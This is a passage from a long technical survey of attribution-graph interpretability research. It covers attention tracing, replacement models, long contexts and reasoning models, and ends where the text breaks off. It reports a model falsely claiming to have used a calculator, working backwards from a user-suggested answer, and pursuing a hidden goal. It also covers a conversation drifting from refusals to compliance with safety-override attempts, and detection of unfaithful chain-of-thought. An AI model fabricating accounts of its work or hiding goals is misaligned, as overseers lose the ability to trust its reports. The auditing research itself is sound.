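Nearly all the prompts are one or two sentences long. The longest in the Anthropic cases is probably the conversation about law schools, which includes a list of five universities and a closing remark. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a much longer text, with a graph for the word "Wait" after a model has written about 1,100 tokens of reasoning on a maths problem. However, its graphs show only how the reasoning model's computation differs from that of the model it was built from, which probably makes a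 long text much easier to handle. The study suggests that length isn't an absolute barrier, but it doesn't show that a complete graph would be readable.

The behaviour can be longer than one token, provided that the decision is concentrated in one place. The extra verse in the hidden-goal case runs to several lines, but tracing its opening "And" was enough to find the features behind it. In the rabbit poem, the plan was in place at the line break and affected the whole next line. Behaviour that builds up gradually over a paragraph has no equivalent place to start tracing.

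Familiar concepts are easier to trace mainly because the transcoder is more likely to have learned suitable features for them. Dallas, basketball and rabbits all appear often in ordinary text. The biases in the hidden-goal case came from a fictional study that hardly anyone would recognise, but the transcoder's training data included text about it. A concept that is obscure to people can therefore still be easy to trace if the transcoder was trained on text about it.

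The role of attention is the least consistent of the four. Attention heads carry information between words in every one of these cases, and a graph can trace that information as long as the main question isn't why the heads attend where they do. For example, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of a couplet's first line throughout the second line. In four couplets, changing the output of just those two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering the rhyme. Since these heads keep attending to the same place, a graph with fixed attention patterns should lose little by not explaining why.

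Qwen-3 appears to rhyme differently. Hanna and Ameisen found that features signalling that a line is about to end cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Where the model attends is an important part of this mechanism, and the researchers needed additional experiments to establish it. They still got a useful explanation, so a graph can be useful even when it leaves out a decisive attention step.

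The traits don't guarantee success either. The Spanish *el* or *la* task has short prompts, everyday nouns and a single decisive word, but Hanna and Ameisen describe their experiments on it as less successful than those on English. Researchers mostly chose short prompts with one clear answer, so their failures probably share many of these traits. To find out whether the traits predict success, researchers would have to compare how often graphs work on prompts with and without them.

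In many of these cases, the researchers also knew roughly what to look for. The capital questions have an obvious intermediate step, earlier work had described the mechanism for comparing years, and the hidden goal was known from the start. This makes the findings easier to check, but weaker evidence of how graphs would perform on a behaviour nobody understands. The rabbit poem is better evidence, because the graph contradicted what the researchers expected and the interventions then supported the graph.

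### From one case to a rate

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", which require only one well-tested example. The rabbit poem is a counterexample to the claim that language models never plan ahead, no matter how many other poems Haiku writes without planning.

The same example gives almost no evidence of how often Haiku plans. It shows that Haiku sometimes does, but it would look the same whether Haiku planned in 2% of poems or 90%. Estimating the rate requires a set of cases that researchers didn't select based on the results. Patel and colleagues' 100 capital questions come closer to this, but they cover only one kind of question in one small model. They don't show how often Gemma reasons in steps on other subjects, or how often Haiku does so on any subject.

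The cases also don't show how often a graph of an arbitrary prompt would give this much insight. The only general estimate is informal, at about a quarter of prompts for Haiku. Publishing more successes wouldn't change that estimate unless researchers also reported their failures.

A case study can also establish that a mechanism exists without showing how much the answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used several paths on almost every prompt they investigated. It uses both the two-step route from Dallas to Austin and the shortcut, but no one has reported how often it would still answer "Austin" with only one of them.

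## Behaviours decided by where the model attends

In most cases that attribution graphs trace well, a reader can follow how the model reached its answer without knowing why an attention head took information from one token rather than another. For other behaviours, this is the main thing to explain, and the attribution graphs of March 2025 leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that this omission affects a wide variety of prompts.

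An attention head first scores each token available to the current token by comparing the two, and converts the scores into the weights of the attention pattern. It then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The scores depend on a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each token it is compared with, so researchers call the part of the head that computes them the QK circuit. The part that copies information is the OV circuit.

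An attribution graph treats attention weights as constants. Suppose a head gives the token "Sally" a weight of 0.9. The graph multiplies whatever the head copies from "Sally" by 0.9 to get the strength of an edge, but it has no edge showing what caused the weight, such as another word that made the head attend to "Sally". Each edge also adds up the contributions of all the heads, so a reader can't tell which of them carried the information.

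Holding the attention patterns fixed and explaining them separately is a standard way to divide the problem. The March papers mostly didn't explain the patterns, which is why Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Neither the completeness score nor the replacement score reflects this omission. Both measure influence only along the edges a graph contains, so a graph could score close to 1 and still miss the decision that produced the answer.

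### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap on 31 July 2025. Their method, QK attribution, breaks down the score that a head computes before converting it into a weight. Let x_q be the residual stream at the token that looks, and let x_k be the residual stream at the token looked at. The head multiplies each by a matrix of learned weights and takes the dot product of the results:

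score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W x_k, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K

This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either x_q or x_k when the other stays fixed. If each of them is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features. With two features at each token, so that x_q = f₁ + f₂ and x_k = g₁ + g₂, there are four pairs:

score = f₁ᵀW g₁ + f₁ᵀW g₂ + f₂ᵀW g₁ + f₂ᵀW g₂

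Researchers can sort these terms by size and read the labels of the largest pairs. The full expansion also contains a constant bias and a reconstruction error for each token, so part of a score can remain unreadable. The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of active features. If 100 features were active at each of two tokens, researchers would have 10,000 pairs to sort for a single head.

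Many models adjust their queries and keys according to position. The equation leaves out the effect of word order in these models, but Kamath and colleagues expect the same approach to extend to them.

A reader also needs to know which heads to examine. For each edge, Kamath and colleagues therefore compute a "head loading", the amount that each head contributed to it. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the contribution of head h is:

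a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here, a_s and a_t are the activities of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are the directions that represent them in the residual stream, and V_h and O_h are the matrices the head uses to copy information. The last factor is the head's attention weight between the two positions. A head contributes a lot only if it attends to the source feature's token and what it copies from there aligns with the target feature's direction.

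### What the new graphs give up

This calculation works for features one layer apart, but transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can pass through a different head in each layer between them. In a model with 16 heads per layer, a route across five layers can use any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) possible routes. The researchers therefore needed features at every layer, so that each edge would cross only one attention layer.

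Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this. One replaces the attention layers with a kind of transcoder that moves features between tokens, and another adds features for each attention layer's output to a graph made with ordinary transcoders. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

They chose the third option and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, as a sum of a few active features. Its features therefore describe what the residual stream contains at each layer but don't replace the MLP layers in between.

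As a result, paths through MLP layers are no longer linear. In a transcoder graph, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. Across an original MLP layer, the researchers have to use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change. If a layer multiplied two features with values of 2 and 3 to get 6, this method would credit each with the whole 6. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be uninterpretable or may hold only for that prompt. The new graphs explain more about attention but may explain less about the MLP layers, which the original method was designed to make readable.

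### Repeating "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this kind of repetition "induction". They had already explained it in tiny models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In those models, a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt".

The first graph for Haiku traced the output to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why Haiku attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this could be seen as "a kind of regression", since older methods had explained such attention in smaller models.

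The July graph shows two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding word because first-name features at "Sally" pair with title features, such as those for "Aunt" or "Mr.", at that word. These heads pass on the information that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match both names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

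To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to compute attention scores. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The intervention did not directly change the information the heads could copy, so the result is good evidence about why they attend to "Sally".

The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to get this result. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, heads in later layers compensate by attending to it. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

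A head can attend to a token for several independent reasons, as an example with a longer name showed. Haiku predicts "Sue" after "Aunt Mary Sue" and a second "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" paired with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles paired with each other, but the two groups interacted little. The heads also had a general bias towards names. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, and they did not study how Haiku would choose between several names with titles.

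### Choosing option B

In another prompt, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The first graph traced this answer to the letter itself and to a feature active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how Haiku picked the correct option.

Ameisen and colleagues had investigated further by hand and found three features that seemed to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They showed through interventions that these features mattered, but could only guess how the features led Haiku to the letter B.

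QK attributions provided much of the missing explanation. A fairly small group of heads carries the letter from option B to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores for option B are high because "correct answer" features there interact with features at the end of the prompt that indicate Haiku is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" features also interact with the bias term, so the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.

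Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B, sometimes also adding it to option A or C. Haiku's answer changed, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

The new graph explains how Haiku gets from recognising the right option to naming its letter, but it still doesn't explain how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war seem to combine with features for the end of the war in the question, though error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

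### Turning "petit" into "grand"

Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (The opposite of "small" is ") with "grand" (big). In the first graph, features for smallness had edges to features for largeness. The researchers suspected that certain attention heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but the graph couldn't show which heads these were or how they came into use on this prompt.

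Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Features for opposites at the query token and features for adjectives at the key token help direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the attention scores, "grand" became much less likely and Haiku began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

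This supports the idea that Haiku has heads that produce opposites and uses them when the context requires an opposite. The interventions concern where the heads attend, so they don't explain how the heads' output turns smallness into largeness.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues also used the new method to find an unexpected mechanism. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers thought the model would first recall that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

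One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another does so when they clash. The first group activates a feature for plausible properties of things, and the second activates one for discordant statements. The features at "banana" that feed into these two features are mostly generic, and the differences between them don't explain why the answers differ. The answer depends on which heads carry the information, so a graph that adds all the heads together would hide the explanation even if every feature were labelled correctly.

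To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head also reversed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several heads check different aspects of a statement and the statement has to pass every check.

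The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Features for numbers five apart paired with the features for 5 or 6, so the heads seem to have checked whether the second number fitted the gap between 18 and 23. Here too, Haiku did not clearly calculate the sum first.

### What feature pairs don't show

QK attribution explains an individual attention score, but the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 5 and another a score of 2. After softmax, the first token gets about 95% of the attention. If a third token also scores 5, the first token's share falls to about 49%, even though its score and the feature pairs that produce it stay the same.

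An attention head can attend to one kind of token if it is present, and to another kind otherwise, just by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *HeadVis*, an Anthropic study of Haiku's attention heads, that they would miss this logic because they examine one pair of tokens at a time. They don't know how often heads use it.

A related difficulty is that a token may get little attention because certain features lowered its score. These negative contributions are available for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. So someone has to inspect the tokens the model did not attend to, and a long prompt has many of them.

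One function may also be spread across many heads, in which case the feature pairs for any single head give a partial or misleading account. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for this in an 18-layer model. They trained features that could move between tokens through any mixture of a layer's heads, and compared them with features restricted to one head each. At the same level of error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Many of the single-head features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens, which suggests that single heads are often the wrong unit to study.

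This evidence is statistical, and nobody seems to have worked out a clear example. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed case in a real language model. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together.

### Replacing the attention layers

If single heads are the wrong unit, researchers could train a replacement for the whole attention layer, just as they train transcoders to replace MLP layers. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a layer of many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the researchers could not solve the problems they had training the layer.

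OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, got further with a design called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained Lorsa layers to reproduce the output of a model's original attention layers. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction in the residual stream, which limits it to a narrow role. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active on each token. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the attention layer it replaces.

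Some of the resulting heads have precise roles. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. About a quarter of the units that Lorsa learned were spread over several of the original heads, which is further evidence that heads work together on the same function.

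He et al. measured how well a language model could interpret Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features in a small model, Pythia-160M. Lorsa heads did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. This shows that the heads are about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, but the study didn't measure how much of an attribution graph they explain.

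OpenMOSS next combined Lorsa with transcoders to form what it calls a complete replacement model, which substitutes readable units for both attention and MLP layers. The team's software library, *Llamascopium*, dates this step to 12 February 2026. By April, people could draw attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads, and selecting one shows the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. The announcement's example is the Dallas prompt, which earlier graphs could already explain fairly well. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives a completeness score, a replacement score or the share of prompts on which the attention nodes help.

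Luger and colleagues point out a drawback of Lorsa, which lets each head write in only one direction. Induction can copy almost any word, so Lorsa has to split it among many heads, even though it might be easier to understand as a single behaviour. The part of a Lorsa head that determines where it attends is also still complex, and that part is the hardest to interpret.

### Attention heads on ordinary text

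The labels in the case studies describe what heads do on one prompt. Luger and colleagues investigated what some of Haiku's heads do across a large body of text, using feature pairs and an interactive display of attention patterns. One head from the multiple-choice case was most active on examples that were not multiple-choice questions. It also helped with sentiment classification and dialogue, apparently by finding whatever earlier content Haiku was about to use. The researchers think this is a single general behaviour but could not describe it precisely enough to test the idea on every example.

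Even a correct explanation of individual cases may not give the right general rule. Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second to the first. The head's feature pairs suggest it should do so for all of these years. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit they had not seen in any of the attributions.

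The study's clearest measurement concerns a head that seems to attend to the odd one out. The researchers generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are in the same country, when one is actually elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. This is strong evidence that the head follows the odd-one-out rule on sentences of this form, but many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit the rule. The result also covers only one head's attention, so it does not show how much of Haiku's behaviour the rule explains.

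One of the puzzling examples shows why the rule is hard to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the apparently irrelevant word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. To explain the original weight, they had to trace what the earlier head had copied.

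### How many more prompts become readable

No one seems to have measured how many more prompts researchers can explain with QK attributions than without them. Kamath and colleagues call the method a significant qualitative improvement, and their examples support this. But they chose prompts on which attention was known or likely to matter, so researchers can't use the examples to update the estimate that graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts. Completeness scores would not answer the question either, because the new graphs use different features as well as adding information about attention.

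The closest measurement comes from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse, and so simpler.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compares a model with a version post-trained to have sparse attention. To account for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', it used five heads for work that involved more than forty in the original. These results show that attention can be made much easier to trace, but they describe an altered model and don't measure how many graphs a person could understand.

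Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting each head's queries and keys into a few readable components. Many new graphs still leave attention unexplained. ADAG, the automatic pipeline that Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, does not trace influence through queries and keys, so its descriptions cover what information the heads move but not why they attend where they do.

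## Behaviours that depend on inactive features, long texts or many steps

QK attributions add an explanation of attention, but they still describe only features that are active on the prompt. Leaving out inactive features keeps an attribution graph small enough to read, but the graph is then better at explaining why a model gave an answer than why it did not give a different one.

### Features that other features suppress

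An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it doesn't show the suppression that kept them inactive. Suppose a feature is active only when its total input is above zero, and it receives +8 from one group of features and −10 from another. It stays inactive and has no node in the graph. The −10 doesn't appear either, even if keeping the feature inactive changed the model's answer. If the second group had contributed only −5, the feature would have been active and the graph would have included the −5 as a negative edge.

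Lindsey and colleagues found an important case of suppression when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Haiku responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it had guessed pickleball. The apology came from "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so Haiku declines to answer by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears.

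When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan and more general "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group. That group's activity falls to 10% of its level on the Batkin question. Someone who saw only the graph for "Basketball" would have little reason to ask about the "can't answer" features.

The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts and concentrating on features that were active on at least one. This reduced the search from millions of features to a manageable number. They then tested the mechanism by changing one group at a time:

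| Question about | Change | Most likely first word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Batkin | None | "I" (starts an apology) | 99.7% |
| Batkin | Suppress "can't answer" | "Chess" | 39% |
| Batkin | Suppress "unknown name" | "Chess" | 88% |
| Batkin | Amplify "known answer" | "Chess" | 51% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" | 99.9% |
| Jordan | Amplify "can't answer" | "I" (starts an apology) | 54% |
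| Jordan | Amplify "unknown name" | "Basketball" | 99% |

The last result contradicts the graph, which suggests that amplifying the "unknown name" features should make Haiku decline. The other changes had the expected effect, but only at 5 to 20 times the features' usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

It still helped the researchers explain a real mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, Haiku declined to name a paper.

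Ameisen and colleagues expect paired prompts to be important in many future studies. A suitable pair can be hard to find. Swapping a famous name for an invented one is an obvious choice, but if a model fails to mention a risk in a business plan, it's much less clear which other prompt would activate the missing features.

They also suggest a more automatic approach, suppressing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This could miss a feature that two groups of features suppress independently, because removing either group would leave the other in place. The "can't answer" features may be an example, since both the Jordan features and the "known answer" features suppress them.

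### A refusal that came late

In another case, Haiku began to answer a harmful request and refused only after its first sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for harmful requests promoted the eventual refusal. The graphs for several earlier words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusing, and did not show why such a path was missing. Other features may have suppressed the refusal features, the refusal features may have received too little input, or the transcoder may have failed to learn the relevant features.

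The researchers compared these graphs with one for a similar request that Haiku refused immediately. Two features plausibly related to refusal were active at the earlier point where Haiku could have refused, but at only about 30% and 10% of their level on the immediately refused request. The comparison suggested that Haiku had represented the dangerous subject and the request for instructions but had not combined them.

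To test this, the researchers activated a feature for the combination. Features for harmful requests then became active, and Haiku could refuse at once. Activating features for the subject alone never raised the probability of an immediate refusal above 6%. This is good evidence that the combination can trigger a refusal, but weaker evidence that its absence caused the delay, because they had to activate the feature at ten times the level it reached later in the response.

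### Long prompts and long answers

An attribution graph explains one output token but may need nodes for every token before it. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 23,500 and a 10,000-token document has about 2.35 million. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of possible edges, because a feature can influence features at any later position.

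Lindsey and colleagues attribute their limit of about a hundred tokens partly to engineering and partly to the complexity of graphs for long prompts. Better software would not remove that complexity. *CodeCircuit*, from February 2026, has a limit of 550 characters, which is probably fewer than 200 tokens of code. Researchers have since handled longer texts mainly by leaving something out of the graph.

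Long answers often have no single decisive token. If a model writes a 400-token letter that is subtly unfair to one side of a dispute, the unfairness may come from dozens of small choices. Reading a graph for every token, at one to two hours each, would take 400 to 800 hours, and the reader would then have to work out how the graphs relate to each other.

Another approach traces influence between pieces of text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" for a graph of tokens, not features. Earlier methods linked each generated token directly to the prompt, which left out its dependence on the text generated in between. A graph of tokens can show that a conclusion depended on an earlier sentence, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

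*GraphGhost* (2025) combines this idea with transcoders. It draws a feature graph for an output token to find which earlier tokens contributed, then draws another graph for each contributing token that the model generated. In an example from Qwen3-0.6B, this linked the answer 14 to number-related tokens in the model's working. However, an error in one graph can send the rest of the trace to the wrong tokens.

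#### One set of features for a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduced the number of nodes by treating each turn in a conversation as a single unit. They averaged the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over all the tokens in a turn and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. Each turn then has about 128 active features per layer, however long it is. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

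To test these graphs, they wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, with 12 paragraphs that each gave a different instruction. They then asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For instance, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" was aimed at an instruction to show all working. For each question, they measured what share of the system prompt's influence on the output came from the relevant paragraph, and compared it with the share for a neutral request:

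| Instruction in the paragraph | Share for the neutral request | Increase for the relevant question (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The assistant's name and maker | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| Give a crisis line number to users in distress | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| Show all working in maths | 6.2% | 0.8 |
| Do not discuss politics | 8.5% | 0.6 |
| Decline questions about cooking | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| State the date at which knowledge ends | 5.1% | 0.5 |
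| Offer a haiku when asked for poetry | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Give detailed answers about marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 |

The share rose in all eight cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increases were small. If all twelve paragraphs were equally influential, each would have a share of 8.3%. Four of the eight relevant paragraphs, including the one about maths, were still below this level after the increase. Someone who saw only the graph for the multiplication question would probably not have picked out the right paragraph. As with Jordan and Batkin, the useful information came from comparing two prompts.

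Turn-averaged features had no advantage on this test over ordinary features whose activity the researchers combined across each turn. The turn-averaged features did better in a case study of a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these, the researchers built a small diagram by hand that linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to dangerous subjects in earlier turns. With ordinary features, the trace led to unrelated ideas such as "JSON", a data format. This single hand-picked conversation shows that such a graph can be readable, but not how often it will be.

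The researchers also ran interventions on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The direction of the effect almost always matched the graph's prediction, but its size matched less well in longer conversations. Completeness and replacement scores still rose with length, and the researchers have not established why. Higher scores for longer texts therefore do not indicate that their graphs predict interventions better.

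Averaging removes most of the information about individual words. When the researchers applied turn-averaged features to single tokens, the normalised error was 1.799, higher than the score of 1 that a model would get by always outputting zero. In another test, a language model matched a list of active features to the right text out of ten 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and up to 95.0% of the time with ordinary ones. Turn-averaged features described a text's subject, style and purpose more fully. They would help explain why a conversation went wrong, but not why a model wrote a particular name or number.

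Der and colleagues also applied the features to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that the features identified the main subjects well. The researchers did not draw attribution graphs for these documents, so the result doesn't increase the length of text over which anyone has traced a model's computation.

### Many internal steps

A short prompt can also be hard to trace if the model takes many steps to answer it. Each step can lose some influence to error nodes, and a single missing feature can cut off everything before it. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". If a transcoder had a 95% chance of learning a suitable feature for each step, independently of the others, it would capture every step in 86% of three-step chains, 60% of ten-step chains and 36% of twenty-step chains. Cross-layer transcoders reduce the risk by merging repeated features, but they can't restore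 a step for which they have no feature.

Two medical examples from Lindsey and colleagues show how a graph can become less informative as the reasoning gets more complex. In the first, Haiku had to choose one more symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure. Features for her condition promoted features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these promoted features for its other symptoms. Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that also appeared in the graph.

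The second patient was tired and breathless and had swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the patient's symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, which would have been the most interesting step, or had simply associated chest pain with heart trouble.

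#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which spreads a computation over thousands of tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* studies one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a replacement model with features for what reasoning training changed in the MLP layers. The researchers graphed these features to find out why the replacement model wrote "Wait" just after reaching 70, the correct answer to a competition problem.

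The graph traced "Wait" mainly to features that promote hesitation words and features active on formatting tokens in the prompt. The number 70 had no meaningful influence, and the graph contained no features for checking an answer or being uncertain. This suggests that the model produced "Wait" habitually, without detecting a possible mistake. However, this graph would not show features for any checking that the model could already do before reasoning training.

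To test these two kinds of features, the researchers removed all 5,623 of them from the replacement model. This reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Adding them to a version that hardly ever hesitated raised the frequency to 8.2. Removing them also more than halved response length, while accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. These results show that the features are enough to produce much of the hesitation, but they don't prove that the model never checks its work before writing "Wait".

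Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used attribution graphs to look for written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. They first tried the method of Zhao and colleagues, which traces every token position, but it ran out of memory on two of four datasets, even on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Shen and colleagues instead traced a few tokens in each sentence, which reduced the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69%.

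The detector classified 69% to 78% of responses correctly, depending on the dataset. On the two datasets that both methods could process, it scored 78% and 77%, compared with 68% and 63% for the older method. Tracing fewer tokens can therefore preserve enough information for a detector. But a neural network processes the graphs, so these scores don't measure how much a person could learn from them. The selection also removes tokens the model was very certain about without first testing whether they matter, so it could discard a decisive step.

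### What a missing path means

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the researchers think Haiku's answer was a guess. By contrast, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64.

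Haiku's claim about the calculator was false regardless of the graph. The conclusion that Haiku guessed is less certain, because it depends on the graph having no important gaps. Lindsey and colleagues write that they can't rule out that Haiku did a calculation they couldn't see. For example, Haiku might have favoured numbers close to 1 or −1, because cosines often fall there. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if all values between −1 and 1 were equally likely.

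The evidence is stronger for another version of the problem, in which the user suggested a final answer of 4. Haiku was going to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed it working backwards from 4 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features on this path made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its working to match. Researchers can't run this suppression test on a path that is missing from the graph.

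How much a missing path counts therefore depends on how often the method finds such a path when it exists. Call this probability *d*, and assume for simplicity that graphs never show a problem that isn't there. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − *d*. The table extends the earlier example of an auditor who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a problem:

| Chance of finding a problem that exists (*d*) | Chance of a problem after finding nothing |
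|---:|---:|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Lindsey and colleagues regard a search that finds no problems as only weak evidence of safety because they think their method would quite likely miss a computation that matters.

*d* depends on what researchers are looking for. Patel and colleagues found the expected intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, so its absence from a similar graph would be fairly good evidence that the model had answered some other way. Nobody seems to have measured *d* for deception or hidden goals. The one-quarter figure for Haiku measures how often researchers learned something satisfying, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would find a particular mechanism.

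Drawing more graphs may not reveal a problem, because they can all miss it for the same reason. If each graph had an independent 25% chance of revealing the problem, ten graphs would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But if the transcoder never learned the relevant feature, all ten would miss it. Researchers could estimate *d* by training models with a variety of known problems and asking people who don't know what the problems are to find them using graphs.

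## Testing graphs by intervening in the model

A path that appears in a graph may not exist in the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that matching the original model's outputs can't rule this out, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. Interventions are a harder test because they put the original model into states that ordinary prompts don't produce. Mechanisms that give the same outputs on ordinary prompts may respond differently in those states.

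The case studies intervene on a few groups of features for one prompt at a time. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests over many features at once to find out how closely the results of such interventions can be expected to agree with a graph.

### Switching features off one at a time

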